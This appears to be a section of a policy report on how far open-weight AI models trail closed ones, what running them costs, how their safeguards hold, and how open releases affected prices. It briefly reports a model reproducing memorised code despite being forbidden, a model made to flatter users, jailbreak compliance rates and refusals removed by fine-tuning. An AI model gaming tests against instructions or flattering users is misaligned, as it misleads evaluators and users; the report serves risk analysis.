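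One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical incidents and expert judgement to estimate what the risk of each scenario would be if nobody used language models. Against that baseline, the reported increase for the tenth release in the example would be 63%. But this figure combines the effects of all ten releases, and the tenth developer controls only the last. If total risk started at 100, withholding the tenth model would leave it at 155 instead of 163. A developer needs the fixed baseline to track total risk and the current floor to measure the effect of its own decision.

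A cap on total risk deals with the trend more directly. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they use marginal analysis. With a cap of 150 in the example, the ninth release would be the first to break it. This seems unfair to the ninth developer, whose model adds the same 5% as everyone else's. Also, if the first eight models have open weights, nobody can withdraw one to make room. A cap works best when developers agree on it early and it covers those who publish weights. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

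Re-testing over time is easier to adopt. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, tools or form of release, and to review periodically whether cumulative progress should change the threshold for release. They also propose lighter checks for open models that are well below the closed frontier. Those lighter checks should be combined with the periodic review because the frontier moves, and a model well below it in 2027 could be more dangerous than anything available in 2025. Re-testing is also more useful for closed models, which the developer can still restrict.

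### When a rival's careless release should count

If a rival has already published weights with a dangerous ability, a closed developer should include them in its baseline, even if publishing them was careless, because attackers can already use them.

A developer should not count a release it expects as if it had already happened. Suppose two closed developers have a new ability that would raise expected harm from 100 to 120 if released. Each assumes the other will release it, so each calculates a marginal risk of 120 − 120 = 0. Both release it, and harm rises to 120, although it would have stayed at 100 if both had held back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes this trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A developer can reasonably count a rival's expected release only from the date when it is likely to happen, and should multiply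 the harm it would add by the probability that it happens at all.

A careless release by a closed rival falls somewhere between the two. Attackers can use the model immediately, but the rival can still repair its safeguards, perhaps after someone complains. It has less reason to repair them if other developers loosen their own rules in the meantime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that some companies' policies already measure risk relative to competitors, so when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the rest falls too. It also reports the Frontier Model Forum's counterargument that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. That disadvantage is real, but it should be counted as a commercial cost of withholding a model, since it does not make the release any less dangerous.

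Developers should also be wary of including their own earlier models in the baseline. A company that always measures against its previous release can keep raising the risk in small steps, using each model to justify the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this practice for open-weight releases in particular, calling it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". NTIA favours marginal analysis, but it also does not think that the existence of equally unsafe systems makes it wise to distribute another unsafe open model.

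## How far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones

A closed developer can fairly count a rival's expected release only from its likely date, so it needs to estimate that date. Defenders need the same estimate to know how long they have to prepare. Both usually rely on the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to about ten months, mostly because people test different things and measure the lag in different ways.

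### Counting back

Suppose an open-weight model scores *S* on some test. To find its lag, look for the earliest closed model that scored at least *S* and count the time between the two releases:

lag = date the open weights appeared − release date of the first closed model to score *S* or higher

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks into a single number. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored slightly lower, at 149.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out five days later and scored higher than K2.6, at 153.5. Measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release, K2.6 lagged by 153 days, or about five months.

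On 20 April the best closed model on the index was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7, so K2.6 trailed by 6.1 points. That gap matters to a customer choosing a model that day. For withholding, the gap in months matters more, because it measures how long a closed developer could have kept an ability off the public's machines.

Converting a gap in points into months requires knowing the rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 6.1 points is about five months, which agrees with the count. If closed models were improving twice as fast, the gap would be less than three months.

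### General capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long the best open-weight models had taken to match the best closed models' scores since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months (given as about three in Epoch's headline), with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model from mid-2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

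Epoch AI measured the lag again in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months and the average gap was eight points.

"Not significantly better" is a generous test for open-weight models. Epoch recalculated its index many times on resampled data and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. An eight-point gap is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the stricter figure is probably closer to what most people mean by "matching".

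The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because four months lies well inside the confidence interval of the earlier estimate. In addition, one estimate covers almost three years and the other covers five months.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, has a more up-to-date tracker. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), he uses a fixed early version of an Artificial Analysis index because the company changes the tests in its main index too often for a fair comparison over time. For each open-weight model, he takes the day its weights appeared and looks back for a publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

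| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights appeared |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |

Not every model in the table necessarily raised the floor. Ergo, at 175 days, may have trailed other open-weight models too.

When K3.1 Pro was released, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Raschka measures the lag on release days, when it is lowest, while Epoch averages it over every day, which is one reason Epoch's figure is higher.

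Mozilla measured the gap differently, using the time horizons published by METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's September report put the lag at about 4.4 months. Mozilla also estimated that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year, but it is more likely that one of the rates reflects a temporary burst of catching up.

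Lags seem to open and close in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides recent history into eras and uses benchmarks typical of each. At the start of an era, a closed developer jumps ahead with an advance, and others then work out how to copy it. OpenAI began the reasoning era in September 2024 with o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to close that gap. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

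Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are too few to establish a rule, and the result depends on the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests and took longer to match, so if the comparison starts from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time falls from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving.

### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. It published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks ranged from novice to expert level. AISI also tested models on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these,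 "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

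AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack, where it did worse than a closed model that was already seven months old and had not been the best at hacking even when new.

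The longer lag on long attacks is less certain than the lag on short tasks, because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. AISI also thinks its tests made open-weight models look slightly weaker than they are, because it did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of them.

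The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the American counterpart of AISI. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and released the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Converting that 44-point gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 32.2%, but the gap looks much larger than K3's 95-day lag on Raschka's general index would suggest.

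In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in Z.ai's own tests, it trailed both models on ExploitBench, which requires a model to build a working attack from a flaw.

Epoch's hacking index is steadier because it combines several tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on that index, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI's July estimate. Both lags are longer than Epoch's general estimate of four months, though AISI's result for short tasks was also about four months.

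### Why the estimates disagree

A general index averages many skills, and open-weight models trail further in some than in others. Epoch AI put the September lag at about seven months on its test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. So even with an average lag of four months, open-weight models could be much further behind in the abilities that closed developers most want to restrict.

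Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and that its estimate may therefore understate the true gap. One analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months on the nine public ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost half. It also found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, which contradicts the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe. The analysis rests on about 110 data points, some of its "private" benchmarks are only partly private, and several older scores come from the models' developers. Epoch also observed that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, so that finding is easier to trust than the trend.

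Cloutier and colleagues explain that developers can do well on public benchmarks by training their models on exercises that closely imitate the benchmarks' tasks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the group's own combined score, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic provides around it.

A model may also score well by remembering the answers. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, it reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden this. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so this makes hacking scores less reliable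 for both kinds of model and doesn't necessarily favor open-weight ones.

Poor hosting, by contrast, makes the lag look longer. To keep their questions from leaking, people who run private tests often use another company that hosts the same weights instead of the developer's own service. If that company has set the model up badly, the score drops. AISI also used outside hosts for the open-weight models it tested. A skilled attacker with good hardware could avoid this problem, so the lag for them may be somewhat shorter than measured.

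The measured lag also leaves out the time a closed model spends inside the company before release. Epoch notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released its public version, Fable. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in July, the lag is two months from release but six from the end of training. If the developer had waited until June to release it, the lag from release would have been one month, even though open-weight developers had done nothing differently.

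A developer deciding whether to withhold an ability should therefore measure the open-weight lag from the day it has the ability. Measuring from release makes withholding look less useful as closed developers do more of it.

All these figures describe the best open-weight model on whatever hardware it needs. Mozilla's 4.4-month figure, for example, compares hosted models with each other. For a model that runs on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI put the delay in 2025 at up to a year.

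### Whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jump

Every lag described so far is for a closed model that has already been matched, because nobody can measure how long open-weight models take to match a closed model until one does. AISI's July estimate used closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI therefore cautioned that its result does not predict whether future open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

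*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study published in September, describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. It found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3 five months after Mythos Preview was announced. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports both models' results on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

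On Anthropic's own harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed all of them. This shows that GLM-5.3 had moved past the February models, but not that it had matched Mythos Preview on that test.

These results come from a company that sells a competing model and had publicly predicted that the ability would spread. Outside evidence supports the direction of the finding but is less informative about how close GLM-5.3 came. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attacks, each with many dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. The evidence for a five-month lag is therefore fairly good for building a single attack on a known flaw but much weaker for running a long intrusion.

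Later closed models have already opened new gaps. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and two months later K3.1 Pro scored less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, by Moonshot's own figures. The lag on that test was already more than two months when K3.1 Pro's weights appeared, and its full length won't be known until an open-weight model catches up.

Because the estimates vary so much, the sensible one to use depends on who is planning. Defenders should plan for a lag of four months rather than seven, since they could run out of time if the lag is shorter than they assumed. Critics of withholding often quote the short estimate too, but it favours their case, because a shorter lag means withholding gains less time. If the lag on long attacks is seven months or more, a closed developer that restricts the ability to carry them out gives defenders at least that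 long to prepare.

### Biology

AISI warns that its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities, and there appears to be no comparable measurement for biology. The closest is OpenAI's comparison of its fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, in which gpt-oss was roughly level on some biology tests and behind on others. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months before gpt-oss, so the lag may have been about four months on the tests where the two were level and longer on the others. But that was a single comparison of specially modified models, and closed and open-weight models have both advanced a long way since.

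Open-weight models' lag in biology could be longer or shorter than their lag in hacking. Developers can train a model to hack using exercises that a computer grades automatically, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Much laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that is harder to test this way, so open-weight developers may take longer to catch up in biology. Developers who filter biological material out of their training data would deliberately fall further behind.

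Closed developers block many biological requests in the versions they offer the public, so a comparison using those versions might show no lag even if the unrestricted closed model were a year ahead.

Until someone runs the same biology tests on successive open-weight and closed models, a developer that promises to withhold a biological ability cannot say how many months this will delay public access to it.

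## Whether a downloadable capability is as usable as a hosted one

Defenders can tell from the lag how soon an ability will become downloadable. But the argument that withholding is pointless also requires that people who would misuse an ability can do as much with the downloaded model as with a closed one, and whether they can depends on who they are.

### Available and accessible

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between available and accessible models. A model is available once its developer has released it, but it is accessible to a particular person only if that person has what they need to use it. The paper divides these needs into three parts.

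Resourcing covers the computers, storage and electricity that a model needs, and the money to pay for them. Technical usability covers whether the person can operate it. A chat window is easy to use, but a bare set of weights requires someone who can install and configure software. Technical usability also includes rules about a user's age or country. Utility covers whether the running model does what the person wants. For instance, the person may need it to handle long documents or work in a particular language, so a model fluent only in English is of little use to a scammer who writes in Zulu.

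In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, with two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The closed models' developers supplied all the hardware. Running either open-weight model privately required at least eight data-centre chips, which cost $200,000 or more before servers and electricity. But other companies also hosted both open-weight models, so their customers could use them without buying chips.

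The framework lists these barriers but doesn't measure how many people each one stops. The best available evidence on this is how much the strongest models cost to run and how well their safeguards work.

### What the strongest open-weight models cost to run

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as Kimi K3, so K3's running costs are a fair guide to K3.1 Pro's. Compressed to half a byte per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to IT之家. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 31 hours.

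Users of vLLM, a free program for running models, can start K3 with a single command on a suitable machine. For most people the machine is the bigger obstacle. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the simplest option is to use eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Dugan's *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (2026), written for DigitalOcean, a company that rents out such hardware, prices eight suitable chips at about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month.

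Hosted access is far cheaper for one person. Providers charge by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. Dugan estimates that a heavy user gets through 50 million tokens a month and pays at most $750, roughly a fortieth of the cost of renting a machine. A rented machine can serve at least 40 requests at once, so renting breaks even at around 40 such users. K3.1 Pro's hosted price is a third lower, at $10 per million tokens of output, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which moves the break-even point to about 56 heavy users.

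So a lone attacker has little financial reason to run the model privately. The reason would be secrecy, which is affordable for a short time. A weekend costs about $1,800 at Dugan's rate, though that is the price of a long reservation and hourly customers may pay more. The attacker could also look for a lax host. Dugan reassures businesses that many hosting companies do not store their customers' requests, but without those records a company will also find it hard to spot a pattern of misuse. Moonshot has some influence over the largest hosts, because its licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and earns more than $20 million a year, but smaller hosts need no such agreement.

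The UK's AI Security Institute estimated what individual hacking attempts cost in its July 2026 tests, using the prices that each developer advertised.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt at a simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
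| A short task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its real costs may have differed, but the difference is still large enough to change what an attacker can try. For the price of one long attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁷¹, or about 76%.

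That calculation makes the cheap model look better than it is. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the simulated attack as Claude models that were months older, and if it stalls because it lacks a skill, repeating the attempt won't help. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might alert someone.

Some people will prefer to run a model on a machine they already own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then priced under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, for instance, scored 53 on an Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. But no small model in Epoch's data had quite matched o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch warned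 that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

Epoch had not published a newer edition of that finding by late November 2026. In a 2026 talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with closed models from February 2026 on short hacking tasks. If Osman is right, that level of hacking ability will reach a gaming computer roughly 20 months after those closed models, a delay well beyond Epoch's range. He calls his forecast conservative, but it is one practitioner's guess.

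Both estimates imply that cost is a temporary barrier. Hosted prices have also fallen. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

### How well safeguards hold in open models

Refusal training is one of the few safeguards that remain after a model is downloaded, but it did little to impede AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI did not report how often the public versions of the closed models would have refused the same tasks.

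In a September 2025 CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The American models included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so the difference may depend more on how each developer trained its model than on whether it published the weights. The models are also more than a year old.

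Good refusals in an open-weight model protect mainly against people who use it unmodified, since fine-tuning can remove them, as it did with gpt-oss. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fine-tune all of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, about four times what it takes to load the model, but methods that retrain only part of a model are less demanding.

A hosted model's defences can also improve after release. Mistral adjusts the safeguards on its own service in response to live monitoring, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*.

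Moonshot tried a more durable approach with K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity data from its training. The company says the released model solves 81% of the problems on its internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Users cannot simply switch the missing skills back on. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights were already public, scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's own figures, so Moonshot's restraint did not lower the floor. Someone who wants help with that kind of hacking can use the DeepSeek model instead. K3.1 Pro still beat GLM-5.3, the other open rival in Moonshot's results, on all three hacking tests.

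### Four users

When a closed developer blocks an ability that an open-weight model already has, the effect depends on who wanted to use it.

An intelligence agency can buy the chips to run an open-weight model and hire people to retrain it. It may even prefer this to using a hosted model, because no foreign company sees its requests and no developer can change the model halfway through an operation. Blocking the agency's account with a closed service would deprive it of very little except the closed model's lead in capability over the open one.

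A criminal group has less money but enough for most purposes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A gang that expects a large ransom can afford that. It also needs at least one competent member and somewhere to run the model. If it rents a machine, the cloud company knows which account is paying and can close it, though the gang can open another elsewhere. So withholding abilities at or below the floor mostly just delays and inconveniences a gang.

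It is harder to judge how usable a downloadable model is for a novice with harmful intent. He has no rack of chips and has probably never installed a model. He could use a website that hosts an open-weight model, if the host doesn't block him, or run a smaller, weaker model on a gaming computer. He could also look for a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. Each route takes effort, and he may not know which model is any good. Solaiman and colleagues note that people have consulted popular chatbots in connection with terrorist attacks, which suggests that some attackers use whatever product is most convenient. They also argue that laypeople cannot carry out sophisticated attacks without first learning more, and a capable chatbot that answers repeated questions is one way to learn.

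Blocking dangerous requests in a popular closed product should therefore stop some novices even when a downloadable model would have answered. Nobody seems to have measured how many would give up. That number will probably shrink as small models improve and easier apps appear, so the second premise will likely become truer for novices.

A teenager who talks to a chatbot every evening, with no intent to misuse it, uses the app her friends use and doesn't compare models. It makes no difference to her that a model she could download from Hugging Face has the same abilities. She is affected by how that one app responds when she is lonely or mentions hurting herself, and by whether it applies any limit for her age. Age limits can work only where someone controls access, and even there, checking ages means collecting personal data, and teenagers can get around the limits.

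### Harms that grow with the number of users

The teenager's case differs from the gang's in how the harm adds up. One competent gang can shut down a hospital, so once that gang has the tool, it matters little whether ten people or ten million have it. With emotional dependence on a chatbot, the number of people harmed is the number of users times the share of them who come to harm, so a popular product can do more damage than a much worse one that few people use.

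In a hypothetical case, a closed chatbot has a billion users and 0.2% of them, or two million people, become seriously dependent on it. Another five million people run an open-weight model privately, and because nobody maintains its safeguards, 1% of them, or 50,000 people, become dependent. The closed product harms 40 times as many people, even though the open model is five times as risky for each user.

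Now suppose the closed developer drops a safeguard, such as a limit on how intimate the chatbot becomes with young users, and the rate rises to 0.3%. Another million people become dependent, twenty times the number harmed by the open model. The developer can't excuse this by saying that a less guarded model was available anyway, because almost none of those people would have used it.

In this example, the safeguard does net harm only if it drives more than one user in eight to the open model, an effect the developer might raise as an objection. Each person who leaves moves from a 0.2% risk to a 1% risk, an increase of 0.8 percentage points, while the safeguard lowers risk by 0.1 points across the whole user base. For a service with a billion users, more than 125 million would have to leave because of the safeguard.

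A developer that hosts a popular model can spread a mistake faster, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it can also fix the mistake for everyone who uses the service.

The floor matters for mass-produced propaganda but not for chatbots that persuade their own users. A propagandist who wants a thousand fake articles can write them with almost any downloadable model, so a closed developer's refusal makes little difference. Solaiman and colleagues note that such material is only as influential as its distribution, and cite research that found fears about AI disinformation overstated. The social networks that carry the articles probably have more control over the harm than any AI developer. When a chatbot nudges its own users towards a political view, the conversation is itself the means of distribution. If a billion people consult one closed service, its developer's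 choices matter far more than the abilities of a model that a few thousand organisations run.

Open weights can contribute to mass harms when someone builds a popular product on them. Solaiman and colleagues describe apps that put a simple interface on image-generating models. People have used these apps to make fake intimate images, including images made by and of minors. A company could similarly build a companion app on an open-weight model with no safeguards. Regulators and app stores could act against the company, as they could with any other service, but they could not remove the underlying model.

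The second premise therefore holds for espionage and organised hacking, as long as the ability is at or below the floor. It is doubtful for attacks by novices, and it fails for dependence, self-harm and persuasion inside a chatbot. A closed developer can reasonably consider K3.1 Pro when deciding whether to let customers automate work at the command line, but not when deciding whether to remove an age check, because the children the check protects would not download 1.4 terabytes of weights.

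## What DeepSeek-R1 and later open releases did to prices

Businesses switch models more readily than teenagers do, and closed developers worry about losing business customers. Part of the case against withholding is the premise that a developer loses users and revenue by doing so. The size of that loss depends on whether open-weight models take paying customers from closed developers or force them to lower their prices. The best-known test is the release of DeepSeek-R1.

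### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that belongs to a hedge fund group, published R1's weights on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. R1 was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek claimed the two performed equally well. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) invited people to "distill & commercialize freely" and allowed them to train other models on R1's answers. It also published six smaller models distilled from R1, and claimed that the two largest matched o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper reasoning model.

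DeepSeek's own service charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Yet o1 beat R1 on only six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both scores, as Ege Erdil pointed out in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. He thought the price gap came mostly from OpenAI's large margins, because DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to what it cost to run.

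Investors reacted more to the cost of training. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3, the model it turned into R1, at $5.6 million, and later put the reinforcement learning stage at about $294,000. The Stanford AI Index estimated that GPT-4 cost $79 million to train. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier experiments, and Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that later analyses cast doubt on them. Erdil checked the V3 figure against the sizes of the model and its training data and found it plausible.

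If developers could train strong models that cheaply, they might need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, calls this the biggest one-day loss in American stock market history. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, but Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, fell only 2.1%, and Meta rose 1.9%. Taboga reads this as a change in expectations about chips, though he warns that the fall came during a busy season for company results. The feared drop in demand for chips has not happened so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

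### The price changes of 2025

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 63% less than for o1-mini, and presented this as part of a decline in its prices since GPT-4. In March the Chinese search company Baidu launched a reasoning model, Ernie X1, and advertised it as matching R1 at half the price. On 10 June OpenAI cut the price of o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, by 80%, to $2 for input and $8 for output. It said it had made the software that runs o3 more efficient and had not changed the model.

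Of these companies, only Baidu named DeepSeek's price as the one to beat. The others may have been responding to R1 without saying so, but prices were already falling fast before R1 came out in January 2025. Epoch AI tracks the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, reaching its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12, a more than 300-fold drop in 21 months. Across the performance levels and tests that Epoch examined, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

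The o3-mini price fits that trend. OpenAI launched o1-mini in September 2024, and less than five months later o3-mini cut its price for a small reasoning model by a factor of 2.7. At the slowest of Epoch's rates, a ninefold drop per year, the price would have fallen by a factor of about 2.3. OpenAI had also announced o3-mini in December, before R1's public release, but had not yet named a price.

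Epoch lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, slightly more than the $0.13 of its September 2024 predecessor, although the newer model performed much better.

OpenAI cut the price of o3 fivefold within eight weeks of launching it, which was faster than the trend. A fivefold fall takes almost nine months if prices fall ninefold a year, and nearly three months even if they fall 900-fold a year. Something beyond the usual decline probably contributed, but it may not have been R1, because the cut came almost five months after R1 and Google was by then selling a strong reasoning model.

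Epoch's trend describes a whole market, while individual companies change their prices in jumps, so this kind of comparison can't show why one company changed its prices. The trend also partly reflects open-weight models, since Phi 4 and Meta's small Llama models set several of the lowest prices in Epoch's data. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* suggests that cheap open models may already have pulled down the prices of later closed models around May 2024. R1 by itself therefore explains little of the fall in prices, but open-weight models in general may explain much more.

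### Who pays for open-weight models

Cloutier and colleagues write that, despite the "DeepSeek moment", "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work." They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

Usage data support them on the timing. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Taboga estimated how many of OpenRouter's tokens went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four leading American developers.

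| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share hardly changed in the year after R1. It fell sharply over the next six months, when their traffic almost tripled but other developers' traffic grew about sixteenfold. So closed developers lost share without losing sales, at least on this marketplace.

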